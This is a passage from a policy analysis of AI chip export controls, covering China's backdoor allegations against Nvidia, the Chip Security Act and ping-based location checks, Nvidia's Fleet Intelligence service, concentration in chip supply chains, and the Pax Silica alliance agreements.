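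According to TRT World, the regulator said that American AI experts had revealed "mature" tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips. It did not name the experts, and nobody has since published a test, code or a chip teardown that shows such a function in the H20. The regulator also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, but this is weak evidence because Congress would have less reason to require tracking if the chips already had it.

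Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

Days later, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued more broadly that a built-in shutdown function would expose customers who use its chips in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars to anyone who learned to trigger it. It compared this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It accepted "find my phone" features because the phone's owner chooses to use them.

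Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted phone calls, and the government kept a spare key to each device. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published in 1994, let users block the government's access while keeping the encryption. The Clipper chip shows that such controls can fail, but it is weaker evidence that criminals can take them over.

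Nvidia had a commercial interest in denying the allegation, and outsiders can't verify the denial. But its argument about shutdown is sound, because a hostile state would spend a great deal to steal a single secret that could stop every chip.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export.

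Later versions are more flexible. A replacement text from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and listed several acceptable methods:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certification by an American-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it still controls and operates all the chips;
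- a "ping" from a trusted server at a known place, which the chip answers;
- other methods that Commerce approves.

Only the ping needs anything technical in or around the chip. None of the listed methods requires a way to switch a chip off.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". In the same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

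Nvidia's engineers may have had fewer doubts about chip tracking. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

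By July 2026 the Senate was expected to attach the bill and two other measures on chip exports to its annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, approved it on 3 December. On 9 December all three measures were in the House's final version of the defence bill and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

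Even after the bill passes, a working location check could take some time. In June, the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered wording for the defence bill that starts with a Commerce assessment of which mechanisms would be reliable (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

### Locating a chip by response time

The ping method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works like this:

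1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature shows which chip replied, and the round-trip time shows how far away it can be at most. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a signal can travel at most 3,000 km in a 10-millisecond round trip, which puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light is about a third slower in ordinary optical fibre, which reduces the maximum distance to 1,000 km.

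| Round trip | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Greatest distance over ordinary fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

A cautious inspector would use the larger distances, because radio links and newer hollow fibres carry signals at nearly the full speed of light.

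The usefulness of the result depends on geography. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that responds to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. A data centre just across the border in Malaysia should pass easily. It is much harder to tell a chip in Taiwan from one on the mainland, because the strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest and light crosses it and returns in under a millisecond.

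Dorsey (2026) cites a demonstration of the method on Nvidia H100 chips in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The industry association's word "untested" is therefore too strong for the basic method, though it is fairer for a worldwide system, which would have to work through thousands of companies' firewalls.

### Delays, relays and stolen keys

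Indirect cable routes, network congestion and the time a chip takes to sign its reply can make the chip look farther away than it is, but they can't make it look nearer. The landmark should therefore repeat the test and use the fastest result. If three attempts take 14, 11 and 9 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,350 km of the landmark. Landmarks in several cities narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

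An inspector can safely subtract the signing time only if nothing could have produced the signature faster. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for only 6, and the limit shrinks from 1,500 to 900 km. An inspector who can't rule out faster signing should subtract less and accept a larger circle.

A relay doesn't defeat the test as long as the key stays in the chip. Suppose a computer in Singapore forwards the landmark's number to a chip in Beijing and passes back the answer. The cities are nearly 4,500 km apart, so the round trip takes at least about 30 milliseconds.

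A stolen key defeats the location check, because the landmark then measures the distance to whoever holds the key, wherever the chip is. If every chip has its own key, stealing one lets a smuggler disguise only one chip, and the same identity appearing in two places could expose him. Stealing the key Nvidia uses to certify its chips would be much worse, because the thief could then create any number of fake chip identities. The researchers who extracted Intel's signing keys in 2025 did not break Nvidia's, but they showed that a determined team can do this cheaply with some commercial hardware.

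Even a correct location check doesn't show who is using the chip, since a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia without moving it. If a chip stops responding, it may be on a ship to Shenzhen, broken, or in a warehouse, so someone still has to go and check.

### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia announced a monitoring service for data-centre chips in December 2025, four months after its essay against backdoors. Nvidia said the service was optional, that customers installed it themselves, and that it could not change how a chip operated. The company repeated that its chips had no tracking hardware or kill switches. TechSpot noted that Nvidia might see a chip in a forbidden region but could not disable it.

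The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A small program on each server collects temperature, error and usage data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. It also collects an attestation report from the accelerator, which Nvidia's own service checks daily or on request.

According to Nvidia, the service supports attestation on the company's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper, which includes the H20, H100 and H200. The service can monitor Hopper chips but can't prove which chip is reporting, so it is weakest for the older chips that are easiest to find second-hand.

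Attestation also doesn't show where a chip is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server data and communication delays. That would be a form of the ping method, but Nvidia has not published how many landmarks it uses or how large an error it allows. The description from May mentions only grouping machines by the site the customer enrolled them under, which would be easy to falsify.

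On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence, until then optional, for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits. It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's view that this was a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China.

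The service covered just over 100,000 chips at that point, about as many as a 200-megawatt data centre holds. A smuggler would not install it on the rest. Nvidia's requirement helps mainly by giving auditors a list of chips that should be reporting, so they can spot missing ones.

No American rule yet sets a general requirement for location checks. The Commerce Department's announcement of the November rule on rented computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention location.

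### Location reports, usage limits, shutdown and secret access

China's complaint and Nvidia's reply both run together functions that carry very different risks.

| Function | Who holds the power | If the key is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting location | Whoever receives the reports: Nvidia, an auditor or a government | Smuggled chips can appear to be in permitted places; honest owners' chips keep working |
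| Limiting use | Whoever sets the limit or issues the licences | A thief can unlock chips, and may be able to block them if they need renewed licences |
| Remote shutdown | Whoever can sign the shutdown command | A thief can stop every chip that accepts the command |
| Secret access | Whoever planted it, without the owner's knowledge | A thief can read or alter the owner's data, and the owner doesn't know to look |

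Reporting location is the mildest of these. Its main danger is that it creates a list of where accelerators are, which no government will want outsiders to have after Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres. A response-time check can avoid this by placing a chip only within a circle 1,000 km wide, which is precise enough to rule out many smuggling destinations but too imprecise to target a missile.

Nvidia has limited how its chips can be used before. In 2021 it slowed down cryptocurrency mining on one of its gaming cards so that more of the cards would go to gamers. Within weeks it accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. The mistake harmed no one, but a limit meant to restrain a hostile army would need to last longer.

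Some limits have the same effect as a shutdown command. A chip that needs regular new licences stops working when they run out, even on a network that no such command could reach. A sealed model stops in the same way when its keys expire. An ally should therefore ask what the chip does when no message arrives, as well as what messages it accepts.

Remote shutdown would also remove the main advantage of an unencrypted copy of a model, which is that it could keep running despite an order like the one in June 2026. If the chips had a shutdown function, Washington could stop the copy and every other program on the same machines. After the June order, it would be hard to convince an ally that nobody would ever use that power.

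A backdoor, properly defined, is secret access, so a function that both allies have agreed on is not a backdoor. But if an open location check needs closed firmware that only Nvidia can read, that firmware could hide another function.

### Whether checks would lead to wider exports

Supporters argue that location checks would let more countries buy chips. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that campaigns for the bill, says that without the checks the Commerce Department must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which make smuggling easier. If officials could see where chips were, they could approve more sales and concentrate on the suspicious ones.

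The alternative is to restrict exports by country, as the November rule does. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Thailand is an American treaty ally. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, complained that the rule risked "vilifying an entire region" and delayed customers his company had already vetted (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He said he would gladly install Nvidia's tool if that won them approval.

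So at least one seller would accept the bargain, but Commerce has not offered it. Nvidia imposed its requirement without announcing any faster licences in return. If Commerce adds location checks to the existing restrictions instead of replacing some of them, honest buyers in Kuala Lumpur will face more paperwork without getting more chips. Commerce could fix this by publishing how much sooner a buyer with verified chips would get a licence, or how many chips it would cover.

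The case against the checks is mainly about trust. China's regulator cited an American tracking proposal to cast doubt on chips already on sale, and a law would let every rival supplier make the same argument. Even an ally that trusts Washington may dislike a system that could later be used for other purposes. Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for foreign neoclouds in less than a year. But if an ally refuses any check, the Commerce Department has little except the country's reputation to rely on.

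Chips on sealed government networks need a different location check because they can't reply to a ping from outside. Certification under the July 2025 draft would suit a data centre run by Google or Microsoft, but a Danish ministry wouldn't qualify because it isn't a company headquartered in America. The ministry would have to accept audits, which could mean letting American inspectors into a secret facility, or persuade the Commerce Department to approve another method. A yearly count by the ally's own inspectors, with an American present, seems a reasonable compromise for the few hundred chips such a site might hold.

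### Checks that the owner can inspect

Nvidia has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' servers. Owners can confirm what the program collects by reading the code and saving a sample of its output locally. The program only reads data and doesn't change the server's settings. This gives owners more assurance than Nvidia's word alone, but they still have to rely on Nvidia for the chip's firmware and the attestation result.

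Owners can partly make up for this by controlling what data leaves the building. A location check needs only a short challenge and a short signed reply, so a firewall could block everything else the chip's management software sends. The reply could still leak secrets, because a common type of digital signature, 64 bytes long, contains a random part where a compromised chip could hide a 256-bit encryption key. With some other types, each challenge has exactly one valid signature, so if the owner checks the reply before letting it out, there is no room for a hidden message.

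Allies could also run the landmarks themselves. A Japanese-run server in Tokyo could check the locations of chips in Japan and report to American officials only whether each chip had passed. The officials would have to trust the Japanese operators, perhaps after a joint inspection, but they would not learn exactly where in Japan the chips were.

A research proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would place a small security processor next to the accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would enforce agreed rules on the accelerator's use locally instead of reporting to a remote authority. Its designs would be open, so the owner and other governments could check that it did only what they had agreed to.

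An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. But a security processor can be small and slow, so it can be made with the older technology on which the Bochum team's microscope inspection worked best. A joint allied laboratory could take apart and inspect a sample from each batch.

Updates would be the hard part, because someone has to be able to fix mistakes in the processor's software, and whoever can change it can also add a shutdown command. Requiring signatures from the maker, the owner's government and a third country would prevent any one of them from adding the command alone, but it would also let any of them block an urgent repair.

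## Concentrated chip production and the Pax Silica agreements

An ally that accepts every location check may still not get the accelerators it ordered. Only one to three companies can carry out some stages of production, and a failure at any stage holds up the rest. In 2025 China restricted exports of minerals that the industry needs, and in 2026 AI companies' orders made memory chips scarce worldwide. The main allied response is Pax Silica, a coalition that the United States launched in December 2025. Some allies also hope to benefit from the concentration, because the United States may hesitate to cut off their access to American models if it needs their factories.

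### From lithography to packaging

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to OODAloop's *A Chip Alliance is Proposed* (2024). A laser hits droplets of molten tin, which give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors focus this light because ordinary lenses would absorb it, and ASML gets the mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss.

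TSMC uses these machines to make the processors for nearly all leading accelerators, including Nvidia's. TrendForce, a market research company, put TSMC's share of world foundry revenue for all kinds of chips at about 70% in the second quarter of 2025. Estimates of its share for the most advanced chips are usually around 90%. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines, but few accelerator designers use their factories.

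Three companies make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2025, SK Hynix of South Korea shipped 62%, the American company Micron 21% and Samsung 17%, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung's share grew later that year, so the current ranking may differ.

TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, largely in Taiwan. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Blackwell accelerators made in Arizona. The wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so the Arizona factory would have given buyers little protection against a blockade of the island.

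| Stage or input | Main source | Share and date | How soon a stoppage would cut output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Slowly: existing machines run as long as spare parts last, but factories can't expand |
| Leading-edge manufacture | TSMC | About 90% (common estimate) | Within weeks, once packaging plants run out of finished wafers |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | Nearly 100% together (2025) | Within weeks |
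| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | – | Almost at once |
| Rare earths | China | 69.2% of mining (2024) | Months, depending on stocks |
| Gallium | China | Nearly all primary production (2024) | Months, depending on stocks |
| Helium | Qatar, after the United States | About a third (2024) | Weeks |

The times in the last column are rough judgements. They matter for policy because a government has years to respond to a halt in EUV deliveries but only days to respond to a fire in a packaging plant.

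### The tightest stage sets the limit

Suppose the packaging plants and the memory makers can each support 100,000 accelerators a month. If packaging falls by 30% and memory by 10%, there is enough packaging for 70,000 accelerators and enough memory for 90,000. The industry can finish 70,000, so output falls by 30% rather than 40%. Restoring the lost memory would not increase output until packaging recovered.

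Spare capacity can reduce the effect of a disruption. If the packaging plants could have handled 140,000 a month beforehand, a 30% loss would leave them with 98,000. Memory would then limit output to 90,000, a fall of only 10%. A government therefore needs to know how much spare capacity each stage has before it decides which one to subsidise. Companies treat these figures as trade secrets, so allies have good reason to ask for them in return for public money.

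### China's mineral controls

In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and officials were slow to issue the licences. In May, China's exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and some car factories outside China paused production.

On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its export controls and said that some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need its permission too. It would decide case by case on uses in chips of 14 nanometres or finer, a category that includes every modern accelerator. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. It also suspended a separate ban on gallium exports to the United States, in force since December 2024, until 27 November 2026, but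 kept the April licensing requirements in place.

A one-year suspension gives importers little security, because opening a new mine and refinery takes much longer. *Pax Silica* (Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats, 2026), an analysis from the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, concludes that the controls let China pressure Washington into compromises on tariffs. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the October move "pointed a bazooka at the supply chains" of the free world.

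The controls hurt carmakers before they hurt AI companies, partly because an accelerator contains very little of these materials. Accelerator sales kept growing through 2025. Rare earths matter more in chipmaking, where they are used in the motors that position wafers, the powders that polish them and the coatings inside etching machines. Gallium is used in efficient power supplies and in the lasers that carry data between racks. A long embargo would probably have slowed new factories and data centres before it stopped TSMC's existing lines.

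### Helium and the Iran war

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers during etching and to find leaks in vacuum chambers. Producers separate it from natural gas. Qatar supplies about a third of the world's helium and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz.

The Iran war stopped ship traffic in the strait for several weeks, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), so Qatari helium exports almost certainly stopped too. If they stopped for four weeks, the world lost a third of its normal helium supply during that time, or about 2.6% of a year's production (⅓ × 4/52). This estimate is based on the shipping halt, not measured losses, and would be too low if Qatar's gas plants stayed shut after shipping resumed.

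A loss of that size is serious for a chipmaker that relies on Qatar, but manageable for one with recycling equipment and a second supplier. Helium is harder to stockpile than metal because liquid helium slowly boils away in its container, so large reserves have to be stored underground as gas. The United States had such a reserve in Texas but sold the system to Messer, a private company, in 2024, less than two years before the war.

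### The memory shortage of 2026

The memory shortage arose because AI companies ordered more than the makers could produce, not because anyone restricted exports. The makers can switch production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but HBM takes about three times as much silicon for the same capacity, according to Micron. Moving 30 of every 100 wafers to HBM therefore replaces 30 wafers' worth of ordinary memory with HBM that has the capacity of only 10, so the total capacity shipped falls by 20% even when every factory is fully used.

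The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). Other buyers have to compete for the rest. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. It expects shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

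So far the largest AI companies have been the most successful at securing memory, because they could sign long contracts and pay more. A small allied government is in a weaker position. It may want only a few hundred accelerators, too few to interest a memory maker, and the servers that hold them also need a lot of ordinary memory. Several governments could place one long-term order together. This would move them out of the half of the market where buyers compete for the remaining supply, though it would not increase memory production in the short run.

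### Pax Silica from seven signatories to 25

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from ITIF, an American technology think tank. The AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, which expresses support for spreading AI, had 35 signatories but commits them to less than the Declaration does.

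Washington seems to have chosen members largely for what they can supply. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* lists chip manufacturing in Japan and South Korea, minerals in Australia, chip design in Israel and Britain, and energy and capital in the Gulf. In April 2026, the two countries most important to chip production, the Netherlands and Taiwan, were still taking part without having signed. The National lists the Netherlands as a member by late June. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* includes Taiwan in the group but notes criticism that Canada and Mexico are missing.

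The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and uses noncommittal verbs such as "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". It lists frontier models among the technologies on which the signatories might work together. The signatories also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The declaration doesn't define a trusted partner, specify who decides which partners are trusted, or require notice before access ends.

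The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), while the US order against Anthropic still denied every foreign national access to Fable and Mythos. Asked about this, a State Department representative told The National that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who runs Pax Silica, didn't answer the newspaper's questions about Anthropic. In *AI Conscious Dependence*, Amigo (2026) points out that Chile joined in the same week that it became clear membership did not protect against a sudden suspension.

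### The letter about China's framework

On 14 August, Reuters reported that the US had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not also join China's rival framework. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter as saying, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in chips, had joined both.

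Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether its text would change. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), a commentary published two weeks later, treats the letter as delivered. It says that the Trump administration assured Singapore in May that joining would not require it to choose between China and the United States, and that by August Singapore had a letter instructing it to choose. The commentary argues that Singapore cannot choose, because banning Chinese models would damage its economy and would not work.

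Pax Silica is not binding, so the letter has no legal force. The United States could punish a country that ignored it only by withholding something else. Threatening a supplier this way is risky, because if the United States expelled Kazakhstan, it would lose influence over minerals that the coalition needs. The Atlantic Council already considers the coalition's members structurally dependent on outside minerals that Australia and India alone can't replace.

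### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The ten signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The State Department called the declaration "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

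The declaration identifies two kinds of asset to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, know-how and production capacity whose theft would help a hostile country's military or give it economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital systems that coordinate them. The governments also propose five working groups, on:

- policies that favour innovation;
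- adoption of advanced AI in key industries;
- cooperation along the supply chain;
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains;
- security and resilience.

This is more specific than the December 2025 text, and it covers theft as well as shortages. The last group could, for example, agree on how to inspect servers or protect chip designs. But the State Department's account describes no obligation for governments to share stocks in a shortage, keep exporting to one another, or keep a hosted model available.

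The signatories also don't include the Netherlands or Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC have their headquarters, though they do include the home countries of all three HBM makers. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days. Without the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, the group can't do much about the two most concentrated stages of chip production.

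*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is politicising the supply chain. The group is exclusive, but China's mineral controls are among the reasons other countries want it.

### Promises and money

| Announcement | What has followed |
|---|---|
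| Pax Silica Fund of $250 million, March 2026 | The State Department said it intended to allocate the money; no public record shows how much it has spent |
| Cargo checks starting in Panama, up to $50 million, August 2026 | Applications closed on 20 August; no confirmed award by mid-November |
| Industrial zone in the Philippines, April 2026 | A site and a plan; partnerships with companies not yet final |
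| Investment by SoftBank, Temasek and Mubadala | Proposed |
| Five working groups, November 2026 | Proposed |

Most of the detail on funding comes from Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article on a small news site that covers federal agencies and links to the grant documents. It warns that an award may exist even if a search of public records doesn't find it. Bean, who supports the initiative, also found few tangible outcomes and wanted firm investments by its first anniversary in December 2026.

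Even if Congress provides the whole $250 million, the fund is tiny for this industry. It would buy about one EUV machine, but not the plant to house it. The fund could do more in mineral refining, where plants are cheaper, or by attracting much larger private investments.

The Panama project, called Pax Pass, would give approved shippers faster processing if they accept cryptographic checks of their cargo. Bean thinks the tracking data could also help enforce export controls on AI chips. The data would complement location checks, which work only once a chip is installed and online. But Pax Pass would not help if a factory stopped producing chips.

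### The protests in the Philippines

The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and agreed to host the coalition's first infrastructure project, a 16.2-square-kilometre zone in New Clark City, north of Manila, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Bean expects it to attract chip packaging, mineral refining and other manufacturing with lower labour costs.

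Maxwell reports that tens of thousands of people have protested against the plan and that more than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica. Farmers, students and activists fear that the plan will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that the plan would use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for 600,000 people at 150 litres each.

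These are reasonable objections. The people around New Clark City would bear the burden of a supply chain whose main customers are in the United States, and the declaration doesn't guarantee the Philippines any of the accelerators or models it produces. The US government also has a practical reason to take the objections seriously, because a project that loses local consent can stall for years. Publishing a binding limit on water use and settling the Ayta's land claims before construction would cost little compared with the factories.

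### Can supply-chain leverage protect access to models?

In *Forging a Pax Silica*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that shared values no longer hold the Western alliance together through changes of government, so alliances should be built on mutual dependence. He proposes that allies supply something the United States needs, such as chipmaking equipment or advanced manufacturing, in return for close access to American AI. The United States would then have a reason to keep the agreement whoever was president. He doubts that a Democratic administration would be much more generous, since it might have its own security objections to exporting AI and getting nothing back.

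Leicht also thinks the plan would win domestic support more easily than national AI projects would. He suggests that Germany would find it hard to win support for building frontier models but could more easily promote industrial components made with American AI. On chips, Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* similarly argues that Europe should use its control over inputs that nobody else can supply, because a leading-edge factory of its own would secure only one part of the supply chain.

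China's success in October 2025 supports the idea that a threat to restrict supply can work before any shortage begins. China announced export controls on rare earths on 9 October and had a deal three weeks later, long before most factories could have run out. But China is a rival that was prepared to damage its relations with Washington, and an ally that depends on American troops would have to think much harder before making the same threat.

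The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh replies that the two sides hold different kinds of leverage, because a provider can cut off a hosted model at once and the user can't stockpile it, while a chip buyer can keep spare parts and go on using installed accelerators for years. If South Korea had stopped HBM exports on the day Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos, American data centres would have kept running. The shortage would have begun to affect new accelerators some weeks later, around the time Commerce withdrew its order.

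That order was also a rough test of the theory. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan host nearly all the critical stages of chip production outside the United States, and their citizens lost access along with everyone else. Leicht could fairly answer that Pax Silica was six months old and that nobody had yet made the kind of bargain he wants. In his later essay, *Cut Off* (May 2026), he had already warned that access to frontier AI would become "scarce and selective".

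Most allies have little leverage. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* argues that Australia's resources and infrastructure are valuable but don't give it power over the countries that control frontier models and chips. Much the same could be said of Poland or Norway. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Washington now puts its own technological lead and larger markets ahead of slowing its competitors. An ally that matters to Washington mainly as a customer has little leverage beyond withholding its purchases.

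If the EU bargained as a bloc, more member states could benefit from Dutch leverage. The EU signed the declaration as a bloc, but the Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, so the Netherlands would have to agree to risk its most valuable company to get, say, Poland access to a model.

Leicht has doubts too. By December 2025, when he was writing, the United States had reportedly stopped carrying out a technology deal with Britain because it wanted concessions on unrelated trade matters. It is also trying to bring home the production it relies on allies for. He warns that the Netherlands would give up its advantage if ASML helped American companies learn to build EUV machines. An ally may therefore have the most leverage now, before American factories expand, which is a reason to settle the terms of model access before agreeing to transfer technology.

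Supply-chain leverage seems most useful in slow negotiations, such as those over which countries get the next model, how much notice they receive, or whether they can hold a copy. It is much less useful against an order that takes effect the same evening. An ally can stockpile a model only by storing a copy, so to protect itself from such an order it needs the model's weights on its own accelerators and enough spare chips to keep the model running.

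### Stockpiles, second suppliers and new factories

Stockpiling is the fastest way to protect against supply disruptions. The United States uses roughly 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, so even at $1,000 a kilogram, a year's supply would cost about $20 million. Accelerators are more expensive and lose value as newer ones appear, but a ministry can still afford some. If a ministry needs 500 a year and a disruption cuts deliveries by 30%, it would be short 150 a year. Covering 18 months would take 225 accelerators and cost $9 million at an assumed $40,000 each, provided the ministry bought them before the shortage began.

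Adding a second supplier takes longer because the customer has to test its product. Samsung announced a 12-layer version of its HBM in February 2024, and Korean media reported that it had passed Nvidia's tests 19 months later, in September 2025. A newcomer would need longer, because Samsung was already one of the world's largest memory makers. EUV machines have only one supplier.

Building new factories is the slowest option. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, with a planned investment of $12 billion, and began volume production there in late 2024. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *The Fab is Not Enough* (2026) proposes that Europe mobilise €80 billion to €120 billion through 2035 for a broader programme that includes a leading-edge complex, packaging for defence chips and a strategic stockpile. The proposal to "treat chips as ammunition" is sensible for stockpiling, although accelerators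 lose their value faster than ammunition does.

| Measure | Illustrative cost | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of gallium | $20 million for a year of American use | Months | Helps only with that input |
| Spare accelerators for one ministry | $9 million for the example above | Months, or longer during a shortage | They become outdated |
| Second memory supplier | Not public | 19 months for Samsung's 12-layer HBM | Few candidates, and none for EUV machines |
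| New leading-edge factory | $12 billion or more | Four to five years | May still depend on packaging, memory and machines from elsewhere |

Each measure provides time to prepare the next. An 18-month stock of spare accelerators is enough if a second supplier is likely to be ready by then. But the same ministry would need 675 spares, worth $27 million, to wait four and a half years for a factory, and most of them would be two generations old by the time it opened.

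Small allies can't finance a leading-edge factory, and a trusted factory under American control might not give them priority. They would do better to buy spare accelerators now and join a shared long-term order for memory. Larger partners should put public money first into packaging plants outside Taiwan, which cost less than leading-edge factories. Without them, chips from new American factories still have to cross the Pacific to be packaged before anyone can use them.
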